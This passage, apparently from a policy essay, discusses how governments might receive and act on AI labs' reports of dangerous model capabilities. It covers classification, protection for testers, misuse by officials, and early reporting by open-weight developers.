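Reports that officials don't act on only create a risk of leaks. In the server example, the agency is worth telling if its chance of acting is above 4% (40 ÷ 1,000), but an office with no technical staff might not reach even that. Congress should fund the coordinator before the duty to report begins. Each year, the coordinator should publish how many reports it received and how many led to action. It should also tell the lab within 30 days what it has done. If it has done nothing, the lab should be free to warn software makers directly.

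*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* recommends that labs report to government AI safety institutes, because the institutes employ technical experts and don't compete with the labs. It also recommends tighter security as a capability gets closer to a dangerous level, with the information classified if necessary. Classification would protect the method, but it could also prevent the regulator, a state official or a foreign victim from reading the warning. Each classified report should therefore have an unclassified version that lists what to fix.

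Officials might also misuse what they learn. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every lab except one it favours. Courts should be able to review any restriction that follows from a report, as the Center for American Progress proposed for the government's existing powers.

The law can discourage testers from reporting. If a model works out classified nuclear secrets, the tester who prompted it might face prosecution for receiving them, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A disclosure law would need to protect testers who report promptly and keep the results secure.

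### Developers outside the rule

A US law would not bind a Chinese lab that sells nothing in America. American labs could complain that they alone would bear the cost and the risk of leaks, but the cost is small compared with their spending on computing power, and the rule would delay publication, not development. The reports would also give some warning about foreign models. If open-weight models trail the leading American labs by about four months, officials could learn from a lab's report in the spring roughly what anyone will be able to download by the summer.

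Officials can test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after it is public, when attackers have it too. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Open-weight developers within a government's reach therefore have to report before release. They should file their test results at least 30 days ahead, even if the model crossed no threshold, because they cannot withdraw the model if the tests were wrong.
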